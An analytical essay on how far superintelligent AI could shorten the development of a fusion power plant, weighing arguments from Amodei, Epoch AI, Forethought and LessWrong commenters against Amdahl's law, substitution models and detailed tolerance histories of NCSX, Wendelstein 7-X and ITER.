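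Sequencing suits such a surge because it repeats the same small task an enormous number of times, and a better machine speeds up every repetition. Winding superconducting tape into coils is somewhat like this, but commissioning a reactor is not. Researchers also sequenced the easy parts of the genome first. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the methods of the time couldn't handle, and researchers didn't publish a complete one until 2022.

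### Laws and individual objects

Known laws do let people settle some engineering questions on paper. The research organisation behind Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got to space. His equation is

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass).

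Calculation can rule out some designs without a test. A rocket needs about 8 kilometres per second to reach orbit, leaving aside air resistance and the pull of gravity. If it burns hydrogen and oxygen, which give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, it must start about six times as heavy as it ends. With gunpowder, at roughly 1 kilometre per second, it must start about 3,000 times as heavy. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder without testing it. The same kind of arithmetic rules out a fusion power plant with a laser as inefficient as the National Ignition Facility's.

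Epoch AI also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years before they were used, but it admits that it picked successful predictions. Even these were predictions about principles. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the exhaust speed a rocket needs, but it didn't help the Saturn V engineers keep their engines from shaking themselves apart.

Relativity makes a clock in a GPS orbit gain about 38,580 nanoseconds a day. Uncorrected, that would add 11.6 kilometres of error daily, according to *Introducing Relativity in Global Navigation Satellite Systems*. Because the gain follows from a law rather than from the particular object, physicists who know the law can apply the same correction to every satellite in that kind of orbit.

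Each clock also has errors of its own. In 1977 the measured rate differed from the prediction by about 4 parts in a trillion, which Ashby considered well within the accuracy of that particular clock. That is some 340 nanoseconds a day, or about 100 metres at the speed of light. A better theory of gravity wouldn't have predicted that error, and another clock of the same design would have had a different one. *The Relativistic framework of Positioning systems* (2007) reports that GPS clocks keep time to about 4 nanoseconds a day, which is still more than a metre. The operators handled such errors by measuring them. In 1997, Ashby wrote, they were steering the clocks to stay within a microsecond of official time.

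Many of the faults that can occur in a reactor are specific to one part, like the error of a single clock. An AI could understand welding perfectly and still not know which of ten thousand welds is cracked. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that finding the crack takes an inspection, which is much quicker than a research programme, and that a good design would tolerate ordinary cracks. This reply is mostly right for magnets, because engineers can scan each one, cool it and run it at full current before installing it. It is weaker for the wall, where a flaw may be too small to find in a new panel and then grow under neutron bombardment, at a rate that depends on how that batch of steel was made.

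### A billion years to think

A commenter on the forum LessWrong took the idea of replacing tests with thought to its extreme. The discussion was about *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a computational physicist's essay on Yudkowsky's scenario in which a hostile AI quickly invents molecular machines, devices built atom by atom from diamond-like material. The commenter imagined 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, who could think for a billion years but could use only 10³⁰ computing operations for simulations and run effectively no useful experiments. The commenter guessed that they would have a 40% chance of designing molecular machines that worked.

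Another commenter, who ran a company trying to build such machines, answered "absolutely not". The founder compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding behind their back, where even a billion years of thought won't help if you can't look. Simulations that were practical to run had made very precise predictions about the chemical reactions involved, but the reactions didn't work as expected in the laboratory. A team without a laboratory wouldn't know which of the effects missing from the simulations mattered. It also couldn't rely on published results, because many of them fail when other scientists repeat the work, and it couldn't find out which.

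The first commenter thought that the same team, given the books of 1900 and plenty of video of the world then, could probably have invented nearly everything invented since, if it over-engineered each device to be safe. The founder objected that those inventions are known to be possible, while nobody knows whether a practical route to molecular machines exists.

The comparison with fingers is fair for facts that could easily have been otherwise, such as which weld has a crack. It is less fair for chemistry, which follows known laws, so the result could in principle be calculated with enough computing power. The thought experiment rules that out by capping the computing at 10³⁰ operations, though this is a generous cap that the founder estimates would take the largest existing supercomputer about 30,000 years to reach. Neither commenter had a calculation behind the 40% or the flat "no". They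 disagreed about how much of the answer existing data and feasible simulation already contain, and making the thinkers smarter doesn't settle that.

A fusion project would start from a better position than the imaginary team, because net energy gain is known to be possible and engineers could make measurements whenever the AI asked for them. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that some experiments can't be cut because they reveal how the physical world works, and these advantages partly answer that objection. It also predicts that builders would have to make prototypes and report in detail on how they failed. How long this takes for a reactor depends on how many prototypes have to be full-sized.

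Yudkowsky and Soares don't estimate how long this would take for any technology, and hardly anyone else has tried. Epoch AI wants researchers to choose a technology, specify the number of AI workers, how fast they think and what machines they control, and then estimate how long the job would take. It could name only one public attempt, by Damon Binder, who estimated that an economy with abundant robot labour could double its solar power within weeks. But solar panels already work, so Binder could leave out the years a fusion programme would need to get its first machine running.

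## The case for a large but limited speed-up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected far more from intelligence than Kelly did and rather less than Yudkowsky and Soares. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought it equally implausible that such a country would transform the world within days and that it would add very little.

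Amodei's reasoning comes from economics. When an air force has run out of planes, the marginal return to pilots is low, meaning that one more pilot adds little while everything else stays the same. He proposed treating intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a particular task, and how soon. The returns could be very high at first and then fall as other things run short.

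### What intelligence runs short of

Of the five limits Amodei listed, the speed of the outside world probably matters most for a reactor. Like Kelly, he thought that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. He added that many must be done in sequence, so a major project may have a minimum duration that greater intelligence cannot reduce. Another limit is missing data. Amodei, again like Kelly, gave the example of particle physics, though he allowed that superintelligent physicists might get a bigger accelerator built sooner.

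Amodei's other limits are physical law, people, and chaos, as in the double pendulum. People impose limits through laws, habits and fears, and his example was nuclear power, which worked but achieved less than it could have because of them. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he was confident of reaching the "country of geniuses" soon but less certain when the economic returns would follow.

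Amodei expected these limits to hold intelligence back heavily at first. Over time, he expected it to find ways around them, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, though some limits would always remain. For a reactor, a new neutron source might shorten the wait for wall tests, but somebody would have to build it first. Amodei said the key question is how fast this happens and in what order.

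He answered it for biology, where he has worked, guessing that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. A handful of discoveries drive much of the field, and the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that progress depends more on skill than on waiting for experiments. Many of these discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thought most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

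That last reason applies poorly to a first fusion plant, which is a single project with many steps that must happen in order. Amodei listed energy as one use of powerful AI but made no estimate for it.

He was open to 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the first is a faster average rate. The two views are consistent because more parallel work can increase the amount of progress without shortening the minimum wait. Getting a century's progress in one year would require animal experiments and expensive new facilities to succeed at the first attempt, and he thought experiments and hardware need some "irreducible" number of repetitions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly allows for fixed lags of a few years, which would delay but not prevent a century of progress in a decade. Such a delay might matter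 little to society as a whole, but it could make up most of the wait for the first working reactor.

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory imagines a case close to fusion, the search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to reduce them to forty. The programme picks six to make, but the schedule of the instrument that would test them has room for only two.

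One objection is that capable AI would also make choosing and checking easier. DeBardeleben replies that no amount of inference supplies a measurement that nobody has made. A laboratory that owns rare instruments has an interest in this conclusion, but it still seems right. However, it doesn't settle how many measurements a better reasoner would need, and two might be enough if they were well chosen.

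### How soon the returns diminish

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025), an AI researcher and an economist, looked for evidence that the returns to intelligence fall. They describe intelligence as a way of using physical equipment well. Once a factory wastes nothing, a smarter controller can't get any more out of it, a point they call "intelligence saturation".

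They cite a study of gifted children that tested two future Nobel Prize winners and rejected both because their IQs were too low. This may show only that IQ tests are a crude measure. They also cite findings that research productivity has fallen by 8% to 10% a year, as more researchers pursue discoveries that get harder to make. But those findings concern adding researchers of roughly the same ability, so they are little evidence about the effect of adding much better ones.

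Their example of computers is more persuasive. The price of computing power halved about every two years, yet at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s information technology added no more than one percentage point to annual economic growth. Cheap calculation wasn't enough to transform factories and building sites. But those computers couldn't design a factory or run a research programme, so the comparison may understate what a superintelligence would do.

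Others think Amodei greatly underrates superintelligence. In *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* (2026), the LessWrong writer RobertM argued that intelligence far above the human level could overcome obstacles that look fundamental to people. RobertM's reasons were that people already differ widely in ability, that brains work under tight physical constraints, and that scientific institutions still haven't worked out important details of how very common illnesses spread. RobertM admitted that none of these arguments was new.

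These are good reasons to think that minds much better than human ones are possible, but weaker evidence that such minds could do without a missing measurement. One commenter argued that the laws of physics fit on a postcard, so once scientists know them, further experiments only save computing power. Another answered that the laws describe how things change but not what is there to begin with. Even someone who could calculate all of biology from physics would have to find out what a dog is. Similarly, a reactor designer who knew the laws would still have to find out what is in a particular batch of steel.

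A harder objection came from a reader in LessWrong's discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, who asked how anyone could be confident that Amodei's AIs would find no way to speed up or avoid a bottleneck when they would put far more intellectual work into each one than civilisation has ever put into anything. Amodei's position doesn't require that confidence, because he expects the AIs to find many ways. But he gave no method for estimating how much of the wait would remain, so his tenfold figure is a guess from experience. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion estimated a 30% to 40% chance that far more radical technology, such as structures built around a star to collect its energy, would arrive within Amodei's five to ten years.

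Part of the disagreement is about what people would permit. One of RobertM's commenters quoted an interview in which Amodei said that an AI with no need to care about humans might go to Mars and build automated factories. Amodei was more interested in how fast AI could improve human society in a way that people could accept. A government could therefore choose to remove some of the limits he describes on a reactor project, such as slow licensing, but it couldn't remove the limit set by a wall test that way.

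### Amdahl's law

A simple formula shows how much the remaining physical work matters. Suppose that it takes up a fraction *f* of a project's time and AI does everything else *s* times faster. If the physical work takes as long as before and can't overlap with the rest,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s).

As *s* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can approach 1/*f* but never exceed it. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the same reasoning to computers with many processors.

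| Physical share of project time | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times faster | Limit with instant thinking | Least time for a 20-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times | 10 years |
| 10% | 9.2 times | 10 times | 2 years |
| 1% | 50 times | 100 times | About 10 weeks |

If half of the work is physical, an AI that thinks 100 times faster than people already provides nearly all the speed-up that faster thinking can give. Thinking even faster matters only when the physical share is very small. That share is hard to estimate for a reactor because design, purchasing and construction overlap. Even the four years between Commonwealth Fusion Systems' prototype coil and its first production magnet combined building and learning.

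*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the law to explain Amodei's forecast. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% must happen in sequence, AI can speed up the work at most tenfold, which matches his figure. But the 10% is an assumption, so the match isn't independent support for the forecast. The paper also treats the sequential part as generating new insights, which a superintelligence would presumably do very fast.

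Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, separated physical work that machines can speed up from waiting that they can't. Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of thinking, 9 months of laboratory work and 3 months of waiting for living things to grow. They assumed that advanced AI would make the thinking 100 times faster and the laboratory work 25 times faster:

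24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months.

The project becomes ten times faster, and the share of time spent waiting rises from 8% to 83%. If thinking is the only part that gets faster, the project still takes about a year.

The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published results, many of them for single tasks under good conditions. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the figures with projects they had led, and seven thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high. But the calculation deliberately excludes the possibility that AI replaces some experiments with simulation, so it doesn't show how much of the wait intelligence could avoid.

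For a reactor, this omission could matter more than anything in the formula. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching a working machine takes five cycles, each with two years of thinking and two years of building and testing. That makes 20 years, half of them physical. Instant thinking would reduce the total to 10 years, the limit given by Amdahl's law. If better predictions also reduced the number of cycles from five to two, the total would fall to 4 years, a fivefold speed-up. The law would still hold, but for 4 years of physical work instead of 10. Amodei and his critics can therefore agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how many cycles a superintelligence would need.

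### Trading thought for equipment

Economists have a more general formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, which they call the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, applies it to the question of whether AI research could speed up enormously without more computers:

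Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

*Y* is the pace of progress, *L* is the amount of cognitive labour and *K* is the amount of computing power, with all three set to 1 today. The weight α reflects the importance of *K*. The parameter ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When it is negative, progress needs both. If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, the term containing *L* shrinks to nothing and leaves

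ceiling = α^(1/ρ).

The note gives both inputs equal weight, so α is 0.5.

| ρ | Pace with 100 times the cognitive labour | Pace with a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 3.3 times | 4.0 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

Amdahl's law is the special case of this formula in which ρ is −1 and α is the share of time spent on physical work. If ρ is zero or higher, the formula puts no ceiling on the speed-up.

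Forethought made the model for AI research, so applying it to a reactor, with *K* as test stands, factories and machine time, is only an illustration. The result depends on ρ, which nobody has measured for reactor building. Estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling on the speed-up anywhere from about 2 to 100 times. One estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of roughly 6 times. Kording and Marinescu use a manufacturing estimate in their own model.

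Forethought gives several reasons to distrust such figures. Economists usually estimated them from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, so applying them to a millionfold increase means extrapolating far beyond the data. The estimates also describe the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. For AI research, Forethought settles on a value between −0.2 and 0.

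Some of Forethought's reasons don't apply to reactors. AI researchers can try an idea on a small model first, and more efficient algorithms let them run more experiments on the same computers. Forethought notes that a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent of the small experiment. A fusion project is probably between the two, since tests on small samples of tape and steel show only part of how a reactor will behave.

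Another of its reasons, which applies to any industry, is that estimates of ρ covering a longer period tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because people gradually invent ways of working that make better use of whatever is plentiful. Amodei has a similar idea, that intelligence can be used to get around its own limits. The pattern in the estimates suggests that the ceiling for reactor building would be low in the first years and rise later, though new ways of building reactors would themselves need testing.

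Even in AI research, it is unsettled how easily cognitive labour can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a separate study with a similar title, made the first attempt to measure this. It found that labour could easily replace computing power in one version of the analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments. The answer for reactors may depend just as heavily on whether progress requires full-sized machines.

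The ceiling also depends on the weights given to thinking and equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that labour accounts for about 70% of US spending on research and development, and uses that share as the weight on cognitive labour. Putting 0.7 on thinking and 0.3 on equipment in Forethought's formula raises the ceiling from 2 to about 3 times for a ρ of −1, but from 32 to about 410 times for a ρ of −0.2. All these ceilings assume that the amount of equipment never grows, which would be wrong if robots could build more of it. The formula helps show why intelligent people reach such different conclusions, but we can't use it to tell which of them is right about fusion.

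### Estimating one technology at a time

A single parameter for the whole economy also hides the differences between technologies. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects fields to speed up at different rates, depending on how easily they can remove the bottlenecks in testing. In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed three steps that would let researchers study these differences directly: define a technology, state assumptions about the AI, and estimate the time or resources needed. Epoch AI's example is an interstellar probe that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward. One possible assumption is that each AI can replace a remote worker and needs only one high-end AI chip to run.

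Epoch AI argues that we don't need to predict what a superintelligence would think of, which some object is impossible. If a billion AIs no better than top human experts could develop something within a few years, a billion much smarter ones surely could too. If the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, the exercise at least shows what the smarter ones would have to do differently.

Epoch AI's hand-picked successes, the predictions of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, support only part of the proposal, because neither included an estimate of how long the technology would take. It took 41 and 19 years respectively, and the proposal's third step is supposed to estimate such delays.

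For fusion, the first step requires choosing what "a working reactor" means. It could mean an experiment with net energy gain or a plant that earns money for decades. A reasonable target in between is a plant that supplies 350 megawatts to the grid for a year and makes its own tritium.

An estimate of the speed-up might assume a million AIs, each as good as the best human engineers and 50 times as fast, with access to all the records of past experiments. It might also assume that they work with willing companies, human builders and today's factories, and that the government issues licences without delay. A second version could add robot-run factories.

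The last step is to list every physical task, find out which ones must wait for others, and add up the time along the longest chain of dependent tasks. In an invented example, making the magnets might take three years, while builders prepare the site. Assembly might then take two years, commissioning one, and the required period of operation another. The total is seven years, even if thinking takes no time. If there is a 50% chance that some part fails and adds three years of remaking, refitting and running again, the average rises to eight and a half years.

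Doubling the speed of the AIs would barely change this estimate. Making the magnets in half the time would save up to 18 months, but only if the site were also ready sooner. Better reasoning would help mainly by lowering the 50% chance of failure. Engineers could check the three-year estimate for making the magnets against what companies have already achieved. The chance of failure is much harder to estimate because nobody has yet run a fusion plant for a year.

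## Tolerances: two stellarators and ITER

A design can fail because its parts are made slightly the wrong shape or installed slightly out of place, and builders of fusion machines have documented this unusually well. In a magnetic machine, a misplaced coil creates an *error field*, the difference between the magnetic field the machine produces and the one its designers intended. Even an error of one part in ten thousand in the field can matter.

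### How a small error leaks heat

In a well-made tokamak or stellarator, each magnetic field line stays on one surface as it winds around the doughnut-shaped plasma, and these surfaces are nested like the layers of an onion. Particles move quickly along the lines but drift across them slowly, so heat has to cross one layer after another to escape.

The vulnerable surfaces are those where the field lines close on themselves. If a line goes exactly halfway round the doughnut's tube on each trip around the hole, it is back where it started after two trips. It therefore passes a misplaced coil at the same points every time, and the coil's small pushes add up. On most other surfaces, the line comes back somewhere new on each trip and the pushes largely cancel. Where they add up, the surfaces break and rejoin into closed tubes called *magnetic islands*. A field line inside an island moves between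 its inner and outer edges, so heat can cross the island's whole width quickly.

The width of an island is

width = 4 × √(R × b ÷ (m × s)).

Here *R* is the distance from the centre of the hole to the middle of the plasma, *b* is the part of the error field that matches the surface (as a fraction of the main field), *m* is the number of islands in a cross-section, and *s* is how much the twist of the field changes per metre outwards. *Confirmation of the topology of the Wendelstein 7-X magnetic field* (Sunn Pedersen, Otte and colleagues, 2016) gives *R* as 5.5 metres, *m* as 2 and *s* as 0.15 per metre for one setting of this large German stellarator. With these values, a *b* of 5.4 parts in a million opens islands 4 centimetres wide.

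Because of the square root, an error a hundred times smaller would narrow the islands only tenfold, to 4 millimetres. To halve an island's width, a builder must place the coils roughly four times as accurately. It is cheaper to design the field so that the twist changes faster with radius, or so that the vulnerable surfaces lie where islands do little harm. The German team chose a field of the second kind for its first plasmas.

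In a tokamak, an error field can also slow the rotating plasma until an island locks in place and grows. This can end in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that may damage the machine. *Error Field Predictability and Consequences for ITER* (Pharr, Logan and colleagues, 2024) reports that error fields as small as a ten-thousandth of the main field have caused this.

### Adding up the millimetres

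The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and Oak Ridge National Laboratory started building the National Compact Stellarator Experiment (NCSX) in 2004 and never finished it. It was a small machine, with an *R* of 1.4 metres. Its main magnets were eighteen twisted coils in three shapes, each wound onto a steel casting that weighed about 2.7 tonnes.

The centre of the current in each coil had to lie within 1.5 millimetres of its intended position. The NCSX Engineering Team's *NCSX Construction Feasibility Review* (2007) shows how the engineers first shared this out: 0.5 millimetres for winding the coils, 0.5 for joining them into groups and 0.5 for the final assembly. If all three errors are as large as allowed and point the same way, the total is

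0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 mm.

That would be bad luck. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, their typical combined size is

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 mm.

By the second sum, the engineers could have allowed about 0.87 millimetres at each stage and still had a typical total of 1.5 millimetres. Each stage's tolerance would have been about 70% looser, and the work probably much cheaper. But 1.5 millimetres would then have been a typical error rather than a limit, and many of the thousands of points along the coils would have exceeded it. The second sum also requires the errors to be independent. If every stage relies on a measuring instrument that reads slightly long, the errors add up as in the first sum.

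As a third option, the engineers planned to shift each coil during assembly to offset its own errors. By October 2007 they had wound fourteen coils and measured how far each one departed from the drawings. Offsetting these errors freed the tolerance reserved for winding, so the engineers raised the allowed error in joining the coils from 0.5 to 1 millimetre.

### What the workshop achieved

Meeting such tolerances required constant measurement. Technicians recorded about 8,000 points on the surface of each casting before winding copper cable onto it. They then squeezed the cable into position with adjustable clamps and set it in epoxy. As the teams learned, the labour needed for a coil fell from about 7,000 hours to about 1,000 (Rej and Strykowsky, 2009, *National Compact Stellarator Experiment Project Closeout Report*).

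Some difficulties would have been hard to foresee from a drawing. In *Metrology Techniques for the Assembly of NCSX*, Priniski, Dodson and colleagues describe how the team stood a coil upright, steadied by a strut, to measure all sides at once. The strut carried only a fraction of the coil's weight but bent the top by about 0.25 millimetres, half the tolerance for that stage. Until then, the assembly plan had treated the coils as rigid. The team also realised that the coils had twisted slightly in the frames that held them during winding. It had to set each coil on small jacks and push it back into the shape it had during winding, in steps as fine as 0.025 millimetres.

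The laser instruments that measured the larger assemblies sometimes drifted even after the team had corrected for temperature, pressure and humidity, and some of the causes were still unknown when the project closed. Many technicians passed through the measuring group, and Priniski and colleagues call the few who stayed to the end invaluable. Those who stayed had process knowledge, which a project can lose when people leave.

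The team assembled two of the six three-coil groups. Of 105 measurements on one of them, 104 were within tolerance and the other missed by 0.025 millimetres. In a rehearsal, workers slid a finished group over a section of the vacuum vessel in four hours, with only about 5 millimetres of clearance. But nobody measured the whole ring's field or put the ring together, and the errors of all three stages would have combined in that final assembly. Heitzenroeder, Harris and colleagues therefore went a little too far when they concluded, in *NCSX Construction Accomplishments and Lessons Learned*, that the project had shown this kind of stellarator could be made and assembled.

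### Why NCSX ended

The estimates of cost and completion date rose throughout the project.

| Estimate | Cost ($ million) | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual design, 2002 | 73.5 | June 2007 |
| Approved plan, February 2004 | 86.3 | May 2008 |
| Revised plan, July 2005 | 92.4 | July 2009 |
| Proposal, August 2007 | 132 | December 2011 |
| Proposal, April 2008 | 160.6 | August 2013 |

The Department of Energy cancelled NCSX in May 2008. When work stopped, the project had spent 93% of its approved budget and done about 62% of the work.

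Strykowsky, Brown and colleagues found in *Postmortem Cost & Schedule Analysis* that the components they examined cost twice their budget, and they attributed most of the growth to complicated shapes and tight tolerances. The machined castings alone accounted for 18% of the growth, and their supplier also lost money on them. Whenever a part missed its tolerance, engineers had to stop designing the rest of the machine and work out whether they could still use the part.

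The project had reason to set tight tolerances. An early study simulated random coil errors of 1.5 millimetres, and the worst cases still produced sizeable islands. But Strykowsky and colleagues criticise the project for applying tight tolerances everywhere, and recommend being "critical and surgical" about where they are needed. One remedy was 48 *trim coils*, small extra magnets that cancel error fields. Calculations showed that these could shrink the islands to an acceptable size with at least twice the necessary current in reserve. With them, the project could have accepted some parts that it spent money correcting, but they came too late for most of the savings.

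Poor estimating did at least as much damage. The government approved the budget before anyone had made a prototype. The project later had a trial casting made but cancelled the trial machining to save money, so the supplier had to work out the method on the real parts. Neilson, Gruber and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned in Risk Management on NCSX* that machining was the only major operation nobody had tried in advance, and that it caused most of the delay in making those components. They think continuing uncertainty about cost and schedule, more than the cost itself, may have been the main reason for the cancellation.

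Management and funding made matters worse. The department had suggested a cost target of about $70 million before the design was detailed enough to support any estimate. It later flattened the yearly funding and warned that an overrun might mean cancellation, which encouraged managers to keep planning for the best case. Key engineers left for ITER. The project held 102 design reviews, but 84% of the reviewers came from its own team.

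Most of these accounts come from people who ran the project, and engineers might rather be remembered for bad estimates than for a machine that couldn't be built. Still, the measurements support them, because the parts met their tolerances or came close. Tight tolerances made NCSX expensive, but it was cancelled because the cost repeatedly turned out higher than expected. It is less clear whether the department would have approved the machine in 2004 if it had known the true cost.

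A superintelligence would probably have avoided much of this. Design work on the coils and vessel cost about three times the estimate, partly because the twisted shapes strained the drawing software, and an AI should be good at that kind of work. It might also have drawn earlier on the experience of the particle physics laboratory CERN and the builders of the German stellarator, who had already faced similar problems with precise measurement and low-distortion welding. The NCSX team mostly consulted them after it ran into trouble. But experienced suppliers misjudged the cost of machining the castings, so probably nobody could have known it without trying. The sensible response was to machine one casting first, which human engineers could also have worked out.

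### Wendelstein 7-X

The German machine is Wendelstein 7-X, which the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics built in Greifswald. It is about four times the size of NCSX. Some people had considered its accuracy requirements unrealistic. Manufacturers had to wind its superconducting coils into complicated three-dimensional shapes to within about a millimetre, which industry had never done. Installing the coils was even harder, because positioning, machining, welding and bolting each added error. The largest error in placing a coil was just under 4.4 millimetres.

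That is nearly three times what NCSX allowed, but Wendelstein 7-X is also much bigger. Relative to *R*, 4.4 millimetres is about one part in 1,250, and NCSX's 1.5 millimetres was about one part in 930. This explains why the NCSX accounts seem to contradict each other. Rej and Strykowsky's report gives the Department of Energy's view that nobody had built a fusion device to such extreme requirements, whereas Neilson and colleagues described an accuracy of about a thousandth of *R* as typical of stellarators. NCSX's tolerance was not unusually tight for its size, but machinists have to meet the absolute tolerance, however large the machine is.

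A power plant would be larger still. With a tolerance of a thousandth of *R*, a plant with an *R* of 10 metres could allow errors of a centimetre. Larger magnets with stronger fields also bend more. In Stellaris, a design for a stellarator power plant, the calculated movement under full load reaches 15 millimetres. Designers can allow for movement they have calculated correctly, so it matters less than a random error of the same size.

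The Greifswald team checked the magnetic field before making any plasma. It sent a thin beam of electrons along a field line in the empty vessel and swept a rod coated with fluorescent powder through the beam. The rod lit up wherever the beam struck it. A long camera exposure recorded these points as a picture of one magnetic surface, and the team moved the electron source to map the next. In one picture, the beam had circled the machine more than 40 times, travelling over a kilometre.

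To look for errors, the team chose a setting in which field lines close after two trips round the machine. The natural islands were too small to see clearly, partly because a beam that returns to its starting point tends to hit the back of the electron gun. The team enlarged the islands by using Wendelstein 7-X's five large trim coils, which are meant for cancelling errors, to add an error of known size and direction. By varying this added error and measuring how the islands changed, the team worked out that islands 4 centimetres wide must remain with the trim coils off. Putting that width into the island formula gives the error of 5.4 parts in a million.

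*Magnetic field of Wendelstein 7-X exact to a hundred-thousandth* (Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, 2016) used this measurement to claim that a field line would be within a millimetre of its target after 100 metres. The measurement covered one component of the error, in a setting made for the purpose. Sunn Pedersen and colleagues had not yet measured another important component, which they expected to be about one part in 10,000, some twenty times larger than the first. Both were well within what the trim coils could cancel, which matters more for operating the machine than the record accuracy does.

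The team also used its computer model to predict the size and orientation of the islands from the measured shapes and positions of the finished coils, and the predictions agreed very well with the electron-beam measurements. The model allowed for the magnets bending under their own forces, which are about 39 times stronger at 2.5 tesla, the strength planned for plasma operation, than at 0.4 tesla. One set of islands moved outwards by several centimetres between the two field strengths, as the model had calculated. People could therefore calculate the field in an empty machine extremely well if they knew the true shape of the coils, but they couldn't calculate how far the finished coils would depart from the drawings. Better theory, including recent AI results on plasma equilibria, doesn't supply that information.

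The accuracy was worth having. *Demonstration of reduced neoclassical energy transport in Wendelstein 7-X* reports that, in experiments in 2017 and 2018, the machine reduced a kind of heat loss that would otherwise rule out a stellarator reactor. Reducing this loss was a main goal of the design.

Wendelstein 7-X therefore shows that a design that relied heavily on computer optimisation can work when built. The institute spent about €370 million on the machine between 1997 and 2014, or about €1.06 billion including staff and site operation. The machine produced its first plasma in December 2015. The project exceeded its budget, mainly because development took longer than planned, but its funders kept paying. A less patient sponsor might have cancelled it, as happened with NCSX.

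### ITER

ITER's engineers set the tolerances for its coils using an older theory of how error fields disturb a plasma. Pharr and colleagues checked those tolerances with a newer theory. They simulated ITER's assembly many times, giving the ring-shaped coils random tilts and shifts within their tolerances. They assumed, rather pessimistically, that workers lower each coil and fix it in place as soon as it is within tolerance, so most coils end up near the limit.

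The average error field was about a seventh of the level expected to lock the plasma. Even if every error pointed the same way, the total would reach only 80% of that level. Without correction, the calculated risk that ITER's coils would lock the plasma was less than one in a million. If the engineers had made all the tolerances about 2.2 times looser, the risk would have been one in a thousand.

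This is good evidence that better reasoning can save manufacturing work, because the saving came from improved theory and computer calculations years after engineers had specified the coils. But the locking threshold comes from a formula fitted to smaller tokamaks, and ITER lies outside their range. Pharr and colleagues included the statistical uncertainty of the fit, which doesn't cover the possibility that a plasma of ITER's size behaves differently.

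With correction coils, the tolerances could be about 3.4 times looser at the same risk, but the operators would need to know what to correct. Operators usually measure this by increasing the current in the correction coils until the plasma locks, then repeating the test in different directions. At full power that could damage ITER, so the operators would have to take the measurement in a weaker plasma and scale up the result. Pharr and colleagues found that this works well if the main coils carry currents in the same proportions as at full power. In one simulated case, the test plasma had the right shape but the coil currents were in the wrong proportions, and the resulting correction made locking more likely than no correction.

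In November 2022 ITER's managers announced defects in two sets of parts that suppliers had already delivered. The first was in the vacuum vessel, a steel doughnut made from nine sectors of about 440 tonnes each. The edges of the delivered sectors differed too much from the drawings, so neighbouring sectors wouldn't line up accurately enough for the automatic welding equipment. The second was in the thermal shield, a set of silver-plated panels that keep heat away from the superconducting magnets. Bending and welding had left the shield's cooling pipes under stress, and traces of chlorine near the welds had slowly cracked them, in places to a depth of 2.2 millimetres.

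Workers had already lowered one vessel sector into the reactor pit, along with its magnets and shielding, and they lifted it out again in 2023. The repairs involved adding metal to the edges of the sectors, machining them to the right shape and replacing the cooling pipes. The first repaired module went into the pit in 2025. The 2039 date for running ITER on deuterium and tritium comes from a plan that the managers presented in 2024, which also schedules research to begin in 2034. The previous plan was to make a brief first plasma in 2025 and to use deuterium and tritium from 2035. The new plan added about €5 billion to the cost. The defects explain only some of the delay, because the pandemic and the late delivery of other parts also contributed.

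A perfect simulation of the plasma would not have revealed either defect. A very capable AI monitoring the factories might have caught both. An ordinary measurement shows that an edge is out of place, and metallurgists have known for decades that chlorine can crack stressed stainless steel. But the AI would have needed access to the suppliers' workshops and the authority to stop the work.

### Designs that need less precision

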